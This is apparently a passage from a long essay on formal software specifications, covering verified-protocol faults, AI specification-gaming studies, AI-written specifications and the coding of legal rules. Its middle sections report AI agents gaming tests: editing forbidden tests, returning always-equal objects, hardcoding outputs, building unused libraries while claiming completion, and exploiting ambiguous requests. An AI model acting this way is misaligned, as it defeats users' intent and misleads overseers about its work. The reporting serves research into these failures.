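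The specification for the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 was missing a law, although its existing laws were correct and the proof was sound. A device joining a WPA2 network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that violated neither property.

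The device installs the key when it receives the third message. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again, and many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset their packet counter. An attacker could cause this deliberately by blocking the fourth message. The key and the counter together determine a stream of bits K, which the device combines with each packet to encrypt it. After a reset, the device used the same K for two packets, P₁ and P₂. Combining the two encrypted packets cancels K:

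(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. An attacker who can guess one packet can then read the other. The missing law was that a device must never use the same counter value twice with one key. Nobody could have stated it in the 2005 proof without extending the model, which left out the installation of the key.

Also in 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the thin layer of code that connects the verified parts to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the designers had proved correct.

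### Missing laws, wrong laws and false assumptions

The faults differ in what people would have had to do to find them.

| Fault | Kind | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi devices reuse counter values | Missing law | Adding the installation of the key to the model |
| lean-zip's parser requests too much memory | Missing law | Trying to prove any limit on its memory use |
| libcrux's specification rounds wrongly | Wrong law | Running the proof that the build skipped |
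| Lean's runtime reserves too little memory | False assumption | Verifying the runtime, or testing it with extreme sizes |
| libcrux's 12-bit numbers "fit" in one bit | False assumption that a machine had checked the proof | Running the proof |

Unverified code can contribute to more than one kind of failure. A proof about lean-zip's compressor depends on the runtime working correctly, so the runtime's fault made an assumption false. No law covered the parser, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

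A wrong law is fairly easy to notice if somebody wrote the code separately, because correct code then fails the proof. But an engineer, or an AI system trying to complete the proof, may change the correct code to match the wrong law. A missing law produces no warning, because the proof still succeeds. In the case of the Wi-Fi handshake, twelve years passed between the proof and the attack.

Of the 29 faults that Kobeissi and Fonseca's group counted, 20 were in code outside the proofs. On these figures, the unverified code around verified software is a greater risk to its users than gaps in its laws. But the figures probably understate missing laws, because a tester who sees a crash knows that something is wrong, but can recognize an allowed but unwanted result only by knowing what somebody wanted.

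Proofs also find faults that testing misses. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs depend on a description of the processor but not on the compiler.

That description can be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved the main security properties of Signal's code. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that nobody has proved, and an error like libcrux's constant takes up part of one line.

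### How often AI systems game a specification

The selection argument applies more directly to AI systems, because training reinforces whatever scores well and agents often retry a task until they pass. Specification gaming means satisfying a specification as written while defeating its purpose. Researchers have measured it mostly with tests, ratings and natural-language instructions, and rarely with formal laws.

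Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something that its users or developers wouldn't want. Three involve coding or working at a command line. These are four of the settings:

- **Data entry.** One of several task files is empty, and the check only looks for an answer to every task in the right format. A model games it by inventing an answer.
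- **Sales.** The valid sales don't add up to the quota. A model games the quota by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague.
- **Customer service.** The model should give every customer a link for rating it. It games the ratings by leaving out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.
- **Coding.** One test expects a wrong answer. A model games the tests by writing code that passes them all anyway.

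Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

To find out whether training causes this, they compared four pairs of models with published weights. The second model in each pair was made by training the first one further, partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% relative to the first model's rate. The 32% increase was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on other models' written reasoning, and the other three increases were at least 56%. On average, gaming rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding settings.

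This fits the selection argument, but part of the increase comes from greater ability. Before reinforcement learning, models often couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading models' training data, so they couldn't tell whether those models had been rewarded for similar tricks or had picked up a general habit of looking for them. Letting a model reason for longer raised its rate of gaming slightly, but for three of the six models the difference was within the margin of error.

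### When the tests contradict the request

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to show unambiguously when a model has gamed its tests. They took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In some tasks they changed one expected answer, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one, for example by requiring the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the input 2. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes all the tests must therefore have broken its instructions.

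GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks on real software projects when one answer was altered, and 54% when the tests were contradictory. It passed only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles with one altered answer. Many agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Some wrote a function that counted how often it had run and returned a different answer each time. Others returned an object that counted as equal to anything.

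The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under the loosest instructions, which asked it to pass all the tests, and 1% under the strictest. For OpenAI's older model o3, the strictest instructions reduced the rate from over 85% to 33%. They had less effect on the larger repairs, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated gaming, but agents then did worse on the original tasks.

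Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried telling models not to use the trick that each setting allowed. This reduced gaming to nearly zero in the sales setting but helped much less in the coding settings. They note that developers usually won't know all the possible tricks in advance. An instruction against one trick adds a law that the specification was missing, and somebody can write it only after noticing the gap.

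### A library that nothing uses

In the next experiment, an agent could pass every test by doing exactly what the user asked. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework. The agents had to write a reusable library that other programmers could build into their own applications. The original table served as the specification, so the agents couldn't misread a written description of how the table should behave.

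The 222 hidden tests ran on a demonstration page, because a library has no visible behaviour until something uses it. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests while working and see each test's name and whether it passed. Ma and colleagues then checked whether four main parts of the table, such as sorting and selecting rows, came from the library.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing part of the library |
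|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Available and used | 11 | 221–222 | 7 |
| Available but not used | 1 | 161 | 0 |

In the seven runs, the agent had written the behaviour directly into the demonstration page. Sometimes it had also written a library that the page never called. To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries. In one of GPT-5.5's runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's code for resizing columns. The same change to one of Claude's working libraries made 12 of those tests fail. One agent produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, and reported that it had finished the job.

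Half of the runs with access to the tests included a warning to treat them as an aid and not as the goal. Claude used its library properly in all three of its runs with the warning and in one of its three runs without the warning. GPT-5.5 neglected its library in every run in which it used the tests. Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, since the tests were accurate and the agents never saw the tests' code. The experiment covered one task and two agents, so it shows that the problem happens but gives little idea of how common it is.

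*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar on 30 larger tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The researchers subtracted the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed.

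Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the difference between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the program. The largest difference was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 for programs over 25,000 lines, so at least one of the larger programs passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Giving agents more steps didn't reliably reduce the difference, and the worst cases often became worse, as we would expect from the selection argument.

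Zhao and colleagues overstate the problem by calling the whole difference reward hacking. Features that work separately but not together are an ordinary bug, and an agent can produce one while honestly trying to build the whole system. Other cases are clearer examples of reward hacking, such as an agent that was supposed to write a compiler and instead produced 2,900 lines that stored the right output for each test program.

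Stronger models had smaller differences in *SpecBench* but generally gamed *ImpossibleBench* more. These results are compatible because an agent can pass *SpecBench* by building a working system but can pass *ImpossibleBench* only by using a trick, and stronger models are better at both.

### Reading "some" as one

People who want AI systems to interpret laws rely on the systems' understanding of what people mean. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested whether that understanding is enough. They told a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for some of them. Someone who asks for "some rings" nearly always wants more than one.

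Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000 items. When asked separately, it always predicted correctly that the user wanted more than one, so it hadn't misunderstood the request. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away more than one.

Claude did exploit a different ambiguity, in a card game with rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". Choi and colleagues gave models each rule twice, swapping the payouts the second time, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing overall. Claude tended to choose whichever reading paid more, though far from always. A version about tax law gave similar results, but they are harder to interpret because several models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less.

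These models are now old and the instructions gave them a reason to be stingy, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment shows that a model can understand a request without acting on it. An agent managing a landlord's flats could likewise know that ten minutes isn't reasonable notice and still give the tenants only that.

### From tests to formal laws

Some of this gaming would fail against a formal law. Storing the answers to the tests doesn't satisfy a law about every input, so the 2,900-line "compiler" would fail because the proof would have to cover programs it hadn't stored. If the requirements contradicted each other by demanding both 4 and 5 for the same input, an agent would find no proof, because no mathematical function returns both. The object that equals everything would also fail if the law used Lean's built-in logical equality, though it could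 work if the law used a comparison that the agent was allowed to define.

Requiring proofs would not prevent other gaming. The check in the data-entry setting is already a precise rule, that every task must have an answer in the right format. An agent could invent answers and still prove that its output satisfies this rule. Proving all 222 properties of the data table for every possible sequence of clicks would not have produced a library either, because none of them required one. A model has also exploited a gap in a formal law by returning an empty list for the badly specified sorting task in the vericoding benchmark.

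So the rates in these experiments don't measure how often AI systems would exploit formal laws. They are probably too high where the tests simply covered too few inputs, but are a better guide where the tests left out something people wanted. They are also a poor guide to current models, since the most detailed measurements are of systems from 2025.

Testing a verified program can reveal that its specification lacks a law, but no number of successful tests can show that none is missing. If lean-zip's 105 million runs had been independent random samples, finding no memory errors in the verified code would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one input in 35 million causes one. But fuzzers don't sample independently and attackers don't choose inputs at random, so even that figure is of little use for judging the risk of an attack.

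Testers also have to think of what to check. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), coding agents wrote tests for 165 applications from detailed descriptions. The best agent's tests caught only 55% of the planted faults, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. Letting the agents run a correct version of the application didn't help, so the difficulty was deciding what to test. Models have similar trouble writing stricter checks. No agent in *SpecGuardBench* (2026) built a reliable checker for more than 63% of its tasks.

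### Searching under a formal law

In the Verified Garbage project (2026), language models worked under pressure to score well while formal laws restricted what they could do. They wrote an experimental cryptographic library in assembly, the lowest-level language programmers normally use. The project's developers pushed hard for speed on six kinds of processor. For each routine, they require a proof that it gives the results in a Lean specification and that its running time doesn't reveal secrets. They argue that the proofs make it safe for the code to be as intricate as speed requires.

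Relying on proofs is sensible here because cryptographic standards determine nearly every output. But a search for fast code can still exploit anything the laws and processor descriptions leave out. If a description were wrong about a fast instruction, the search could select code that used it, and that code could have a valid proof even though it was incorrect. Running the code on real chips would probably reveal most such errors, but might miss one that affected only a few rare inputs.

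A controlled experiment could measure the effect of search directly. Researchers could take specifications that experts consider complete and delete one law from each. They would then ask AI agents for the fastest program they can prove correct under the remaining laws. For example, without the law that a sorting program's output must be a permutation of its input, the fastest program returns an empty list. The researchers would know which law they deleted, so they could check every accepted program against it.

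Researchers could vary three things: whether breaking the deleted law makes a program faster, how long the agents search, and whether the agents also receive a description of the task in words. If the selection argument is right, agents would rarely break the law when they gained nothing by it. When breaking it made the program faster, they would do so more often the longer they searched. If longer searches made no difference, people could worry much less about gaps in formal laws. If the description in words stopped agents from breaking the law for speed, even after long searches, that would be good evidence for interpreting laws instead of completing them.

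Sorting programs can't hurt anyone, so the researchers would also need simulated tasks in which the deleted law prevents serious harm, such as overloading a power line. Agents might behave better when the harm is obvious, but they might also do so only because they recognise a test. Models occasionally mentioned being tested in experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues.

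## Whether AI can write the missing specification

Gaps in a specification would matter much less if AI systems could find them and write the missing laws. Models are already good at proving that a program satisfies a given law. Turning a request in words into a formal specification, called specification autoformalization, is a different task, and the results are harder to check.

### The price of a proof

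In vericoding, an AI system writes a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program satisfies it. *A benchmark for vericoding*, published in September 2025, collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and reported baseline results. Between them, nine models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

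A year later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 programming-contest problems. The model received the specification and the code, so it only had to find the proofs. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. When VeriContest came out in May 2026, the best model could prove only 14% of the problems. The comparison favors Opus, which worked in Lean and could revise its proofs, while the earlier model had to use Verus and had one attempt at each problem. But when Opus used Verus, it still proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

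AI systems still have trouble with harder programs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that proved or disproved all 189 statements in an older benchmark, but proved only 52.7% of 2,000 harder ones with a limit of 30 minutes each. That figure somewhat understates the system's ability, because the software that generated the harder statements is designed to produce some false ones. *AutoSpec* (2026) tests agents on existing Rust programs. The strongest agent verified half the tasks in one tier, and loops and recursion remained difficult even after the agents received guidance on the tools.

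Making proofs easier to produce also makes missing laws easier to notice. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. Only 6 of those programs passed the contest's own tests, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. Translating the programs into Python may have slowed them down, but *P³* (2026) reports the same problem on other benchmarks, where agents sometimes met the specification with exponential-time algorithms because no law limited running time.

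### Testing a specification

People usually ask a model for a specification because experts haven't already written a correct one, so a prover has no correct version to check for equivalence with the model's. People can instead test the model's specification on individual cases where they know the right verdict. This requires four kinds of test. The table's examples are for a program that finds the first position of a number in an ordered list, counting from 0.

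| Test case | Correct verdict | Example | Fault exposed by a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The precondition is too strict, perhaps because it forbids repeats |
| Invalid input | Reject | The list 3, 2, 3 | The precondition is too loose |
| Right output | Accept | "Not found" for 24 in the first list | The postcondition is too strict |
| Wrong output | Reject | Position 3 for 20 in the first list | The postcondition is too loose |

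*Verus-SpecGym* applies all four to Verus-SpecBench, a set of 581 tasks from the programming contest website Codeforces. An agent reads the problem in words and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes. It can test its draft on three sample cases that a correct specification accepts. A tool then turns the specification into a program that answers yes or no, and runs it on hidden cases of all four kinds. The agent solves the task only if every answer is right.

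Good examples of wrong outputs are hard to invent because they should look almost right. Codeforces has a supply of them because contestants can "hack" each other by submitting an input that might break a rival's program. If the hack works, the rival's answer becomes a wrong output that the specification must reject. The average task has 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs.

### Four sticks

One task is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle from a list of stick lengths. If several rectangles are possible, the answer must have the smallest P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area.

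OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a law requiring the four sticks to come from the list and form a rectangle. It also wrote a formula for comparing a rectangle with sides a and b to one with sides c and d:

(a + b)² × c × d ≤ (c + d)² × a × b.

This is true exactly when the first rectangle's P²/S is no greater than the second's. But the model never used P²/S in its law.

In one hidden case, the list included two sticks of length 9, two of length 15 and several of length 1. A contestant's program chose 9, 9, 15 and 15, which make a rectangle with a perimeter of 48 and an area of 135, so P²/S is about 17.07. That answer is wrong because four sticks of length 1 make a square with a perimeter of 4 and an area of 1, which gives a lower P²/S of 16. The model's law still accepts the contestant's answer, so a program that returned the first rectangle it found could have a valid proof.

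The repair is a short requirement that no other rectangle from the list has a smaller P²/S. The model had already written the comparison this requires, so the gap is weak evidence of how hard the law was to express. The model lacked a person or test to reveal that the law didn't use the comparison.

### How often models get it wrong

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the Verus-SpecBench tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%, and many of their specifications didn't compile. Codex would have scored 77% if the benchmark had tested only valid inputs and correct outputs. So nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted all of those but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output.

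In most of these failures, the model could still solve the problem. The researchers could test Codex's Python code for 187 tasks where it had written a wrong specification, and the code was correct for 153 of them. Similarly, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 92% of VeriContest's problems but an acceptable specification for only 48%.

Specifications also failed by being too strong. In one task, the input is n rectangles, at least n − 1 of which are guaranteed to share a point, and the program has to find such a point. Codex and Gemini both left this guarantee out of the precondition, so their specifications accepted inputs with no such point. No program can satisfy such a specification if its postcondition is correct. In another task, which asks how many points lie inside a set of circles, Gemini wrote a complicated calculation that rejected correct answers. Opus specified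 the count correctly by describing it column by column.

Some low scores reflect the prover's limits more than the quality of the specifications. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had models write Rocq specifications for the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. A specification passed if Gemini 3 Pro could prove that it accepted every correct output and couldn't prove that it accepted any incorrect one. The best model scored 28%. But when experts wrote the specifications, Gemini could complete the proofs about correct outputs for only 30%. A perfect specification writer might therefore have scored little better than the best model.

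All these results come from models older than Opus 5.5, which did the VeriContest proofs. Models improved very quickly at writing proofs between May and October 2026, and they may have improved at writing specifications too. But contest problems are unusually easy to specify, because their descriptions are meant to settle every case and a judge has already decided which answers are right.

### What "verified" can mean

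A single figure for verified programs can hide the absence of any useful specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured three things separately:

- whether the verifier accepts the program
- whether the postcondition refers to something defined in a separate specification
- whether the specification captures what the user asked for, as far as tests can show.

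Using Claude Opus 4.7, researchers rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny before converting them to Python. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. For most of the programs, Dafny had proved little more than that they would finish and wouldn't break the language's basic rules.

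The programs were mostly right, and 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the proofs gave almost no extra reason to trust them. The model wasn't necessarily avoiding hard proofs, since the example in its instructions had no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues point out that their second measure is crude. It rejects a good postcondition written directly into the program and accepts a reference to a definition that is always true.

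The VCG system requires every postcondition to refer to a separate specification. Of its fully verified Rust programs, 124 out of 1,080 (11%) still failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 out of 1,545 (15%) on part of VeriContest. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but a translation error or a time limit could also make a verified program fail.

The third measure gives a more worrying result when applied directly to the specifications. VCG produced 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed the benchmark's checks on their preconditions and postconditions. Most of the laws were therefore wrong even though the programs appeared to be right. Users who ran a program with a wrong law might never notice, but they couldn't rely on the proof for cases the tests hadn't covered. Neither could someone who later asked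 for a faster program under the same law.

### One misunderstanding, written twice

A shop asks an AI system for software that gives free delivery "on orders over $50". The system interprets this as "$50 or more" and uses that condition in both the program and the law. The program is proved to satisfy the law, but the shop gives away deliveries it meant to charge for. Tests written by the same system would probably pass too.

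If the model misreads one request in ten and carries each mistake into both the program and the law, one request in ten produces a wrong program that passes verification. If two writers each misread one request in ten independently, both would misread only one in a hundred, and even then they might not make the same mistake. A proof is therefore much better evidence when the law and the program come from separate readings of the request.

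Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a model can see a faulty program while writing its specification. They gave each of three models 903 wrong C programs written by human contestants, along with each program's requirement in words, but didn't say that the code was wrong. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that the study classified as faithful to the requirement.

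Sometimes the wrong program passed. Across the three models, the study attributed 111 of these cases to a specification that repeated the program's mistake, and 74 to a specification too weak to catch it. These counts are approximate because the classification relied on test cases, agreed only moderately with human judgement, and couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications. The models also ran with their reasoning turned off.

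Verification can favour specifications that copy the code. One requirement defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and a correct program calculates its size as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote the law that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved this immediately. Given the requirement as well, it wrote a law that followed the step-by-step definition. This law is closer to the requirement, but the verifier couldn't prove that the program's formula satisfies it. The copied law would have been just as easy to prove if the formula had been wrong. A developer who keeps whichever specification verifies will therefore tend to keep the copies.

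A law can resemble the program without being circular, because circularity depends more on where the law came from than on what it looks like. VeriContest's law for reversing the digits of a number builds the answer one digit at a time, much as the program does. But experts reviewed that law, and the benchmark tests it against cases that don't depend on the program.

### Separating the law from the program

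Wang and colleagues had the model work out what the requirement implied before showing it the code. This alone raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709. Adding up to three rounds of repair, using the verifier's feedback and a model acting as judge, raised it to 799, or 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. This is understandable, because changing the law to match the faulty program also makes a failed proof succeed.

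Amazon's system has one agent write each statement, then freezes the statement before a second agent tries to prove it, so the second agent can't switch to an easier one. But the first agent is given the whole program, so it can still copy a mistake from the program into the statement. A model can also miss mistakes when it checks its own work. When Codex judged its own specifications on Verus-SpecBench, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests.

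A better approach is to have several models each write a specification from the request alone, without seeing the program or each other's work. A tool can then look for behaviour that one specification accepts and another rejects, which would mean that at least one of them is wrong.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. If the failures of Gemini, Codex and Opus on Verus-SpecBench were independent, all three would fail on about 0.222 × 0.422 × 0.489 = 0.046 of the 581 tasks, or 27. All three failed on 95. This isn't surprising, since some tasks are hard for every model, and the three may have made different mistakes on the same task. But in the task about overlapping rectangles, Codex and Gemini left out the same promise, so comparing their preconditions wouldn't have revealed the omission.

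Comparing two laws can expose one gap and miss another, as in the stick problem. The model Kimi K2.6 wrote a law that required only that the answer consist of two equal pairs, so it accepted 12, 12, 1, 1 when the list had no stick of length 12. Comparing this law with Codex's would expose the error, because Codex's law required the sticks to be in the list. But both laws accept 9, 9, 15, 15, so the comparison would not reveal that both fail to require the best rectangle.

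Comparing repeated attempts by one model would also help. Codex tried all 581 tasks three times. It was right every time on 202, wrong every time on 142, and right on some attempts but wrong on others on 237. A comparison that could find every difference would flag all 237, without anyone knowing which attempt was right. It would also flag any of the 142 on which the three attempts were wrong in different ways.

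### Examples and questions

People can supply the independent evidence by giving examples of behaviour they would accept and behaviour they would reject. Yang and colleagues note that their method could run without an existing program, using such examples together with a description in words and the function's signature (the types of its inputs and outputs). On Verus-SpecBench, the first few dozen tests of each kind caught most of the faults that the full set did.

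Those tests came from contestants who had worked to break real programs. A shop owner ordering new software has no such tests, and is likely to give typical orders as examples instead of an order for exactly $50. The examples need to fall near the edges of the law, which people tend not to think about.

A model can help by generating questions for the owner. If one draft gives free delivery at $50 and another doesn't, the tool can show the owner an order for exactly $50 and ask what should happen, so the owner doesn't need to read any logic. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to choose among eight drafts with different meanings if each question eliminates half of the remaining drafts. The method fails if all eight share the same omission, as Codex and Kimi did with the smallest rectangle. A large system would also raise far more questions than anyone wants to answer, so the tool would have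 to select the ones that matter.

Comparison and questions work well together because the models only have to find a case, while a person says what should happen in it. It is still unclear how many of the answers a model could have supplied.

### Predicting what people want

The benchmark results are weak evidence for Dodds's claim that a model can't tell people what to want. The problem about sticks explicitly required the smallest P²/S, so Codex failed to write down something people had already decided. Better models could eliminate nearly all such mistakes without affecting Dodds's argument, which is about cases where nobody has decided what they want.

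The best reply is that many of those decisions are predictable. Nobody has to tell a competent programmer that an order shouldn't have a negative price. A model trained on the terms of thousands of shops may be able to predict what most owners would choose for an order of exactly $50. Clients who have never considered a case may be happy with a sensible default, and the model can ask only about cases where its prediction is uncertain.

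Predicting people's preferences has two limits. Hart's example of the toy car in the park suggests that people sometimes form a preference only when they face the case, so there may be nothing to predict beforehand. People can also want incompatible things. If the owner wants to charge for delivery at $50 and the customers don't, a model could predict both preferences perfectly, but that wouldn't determine which should become the law. Dodds is probably right that someone needs the authority to decide, but people may have far fewer decisions to make than his argument suggests.

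An experiment could measure how many of a client's unstated choices a model can predict. Researchers could recruit people who are ordering real software and have a model list cases that their requests don't settle, recording what it expects each client to choose. The clients would then decide each case without seeing the predictions, and decide the same cases again a month later.

Suppose clients repeated their own answers 85% of the time. If the model's predictions matched their first answers about as often, the model could fill most gaps nearly as well as asking the clients once, which would be strong evidence against Dodds. If its predictions matched only 60% of the time, people would still have to make most of the choices. On questions where clients' second answers matched their first little more often than chance, the clients would have no stable preference to predict.

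The researchers should also show a separate group of clients a proposed answer before they choose, and reverse the proposal for half of them. If clients accepted "free at $50" and "not free at $50" equally often, their approval would not be evidence that the model's proposal matched what they wanted.

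## What happens when legal rules are coded or applied by a model

Each time people have translated a legal rule into code or had a language model read it, they have had to make decisions that the law left open. Legal rules look easier to turn into specifications than a shop's rules, because a legislature has already debated them and courts have often settled the common disputes, while the shop's owner may never have thought about an order for exactly $50.

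### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit is about as simple as a law can be. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each wrote a program to issue mock tickets for violations. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

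Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports that a group told to implement the letter of the law issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive, about one every eight seconds. A group told to implement the law's intent issued one ticket. The driver had rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour.

To see the programmers' choices more clearly, suppose the limit is 55 and ten consecutive readings are 54, 56, 57, 56, 54, 56, 61, 62, 56 and 54.

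| What counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 7 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Each stretch more than 5 mph above it | 1 |
| Each stretch more than 10 mph above it | 0 |

The posted speed limit alone doesn't determine whether the answer is seven or two. The last two rows add a tolerance like the one police officers usually allow. A tolerance is reasonable because the real car sometimes went over the limit on hills even with cruise control set to it.

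Another group worked from a detailed written specification checked by a computer scientist and an attorney, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Such a specification can make the programs more alike, but only because the people who wrote it have already decided what counts as an offence.

The programmers were students without legal training, so lawyers might have done better. But *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a study in which legally trained people coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Even so, their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the meaning of key terms.

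### Laws written as programs

In 1986, Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program, the best-known early attempt to code a whole statute. A logic program consists of rules like "this is true if those are true", which the computer combines to answer questions. The Act's first rule fits this form well. It says that a person is a citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and, at the time of the birth, a parent was a citizen or had settled there.

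The next rule is harder to code because it treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as meeting these conditions "unless the contrary is shown". A logic program normally treats whatever it can't prove as false, so it would make the child a citizen today and might withdraw the citizenship if a foreign parent appeared ten years later. Somebody has to decide whether the law means that. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) credits the 1986 project with the idea that coding a law exposes such imprecision.

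Some laws are much easier to code than others. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) distinguishes laws that describe how to calculate a result, such as income tax, from laws that only require the result to have some property, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring. A programmer can follow a tax law step by step, but a ban on discrimination gives no steps to follow. Checking a single decision is often not enough to tell whether the ban was broken, because the discrimination appears only across many decisions.

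Even a law that describes a calculation can be unclear. A sentence may combine "and" and "or" ambiguously, or two articles may give different amounts for the same thing. Merigoux thinks legislators can fix these faults fairly easily by stating what they meant. Terms that they left open on purpose are a bigger problem. In Bae's example from Germany, hospitals have to carry out a minimum number of certain procedures. If a hospital falls below the minimum, permission to continue can depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts", and Bae doesn't think anyone can encode that judgement. Over four years of decisions, the share of such hospital sites allowed to continue rose from 34% to 64%.

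France has gone furthest in coding its tax and benefit rules. Its tax code is about 3,500 pages long, and the tax authority uses a program written in a language it designed in 1990 to calculate what people owe. Researchers have worked with the authority to define that language exactly and build a modern compiler for it, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022). Bae reports that the new compiler passed all 476 usable tests from the authority's 2018 collection.

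Some of the same researchers designed Catala, a programming language for law. A lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together and put each piece of code next to the passage it implements. In Merigoux's example, the programmer assumes that every child belongs to one household, the lawyer asks about parents who share custody, and they look for a provision that covers this case. The method has found mistakes. A Catala version of French family benefits agreed with the official calculator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another program that encodes the law.

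Catala's designers also tested whether lawyers could check the code. They gave French lawyers a two-hour course and showed them code with a deliberate bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them spotted the bug, according to *Catala* (2021). The designers found this very encouraging after so little training, but it also suggests that a lawyer's approval may be weak evidence that the code is right.

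A program also has to be ready before the courts have ruled. Tax offices face new provisions every year and need working software by the time they collect the tax. The software applies only the reading its designers chose, even though a taxpayer can argue for a different one in court until a judge decides. Merigoux suggests that a special court could rule on imaginary cases submitted by programmers, and that its rulings would carry less authority than rulings on real cases. Someone entitled to make the decisions would then make them, but the programmers would still have to think of the cases.

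### An election that depends on the order of the sums

A law can be clearly worded and still not determine what a program should do. Coppola studied how Italy distributes each party's seats in the lower house among the constituencies. A party stops receiving leftover seats once it has reached its national total, but the law doesn't specify the order of the calculations.

Suppose a party is owed one more seat and has the strongest claim to the last seat in both Milan and Naples. If officials start with Milan, the party wins there and another party takes the seat in Naples. If they start with Naples, the results are reversed. Each party gets the same number of seats either way, but different people enter parliament.

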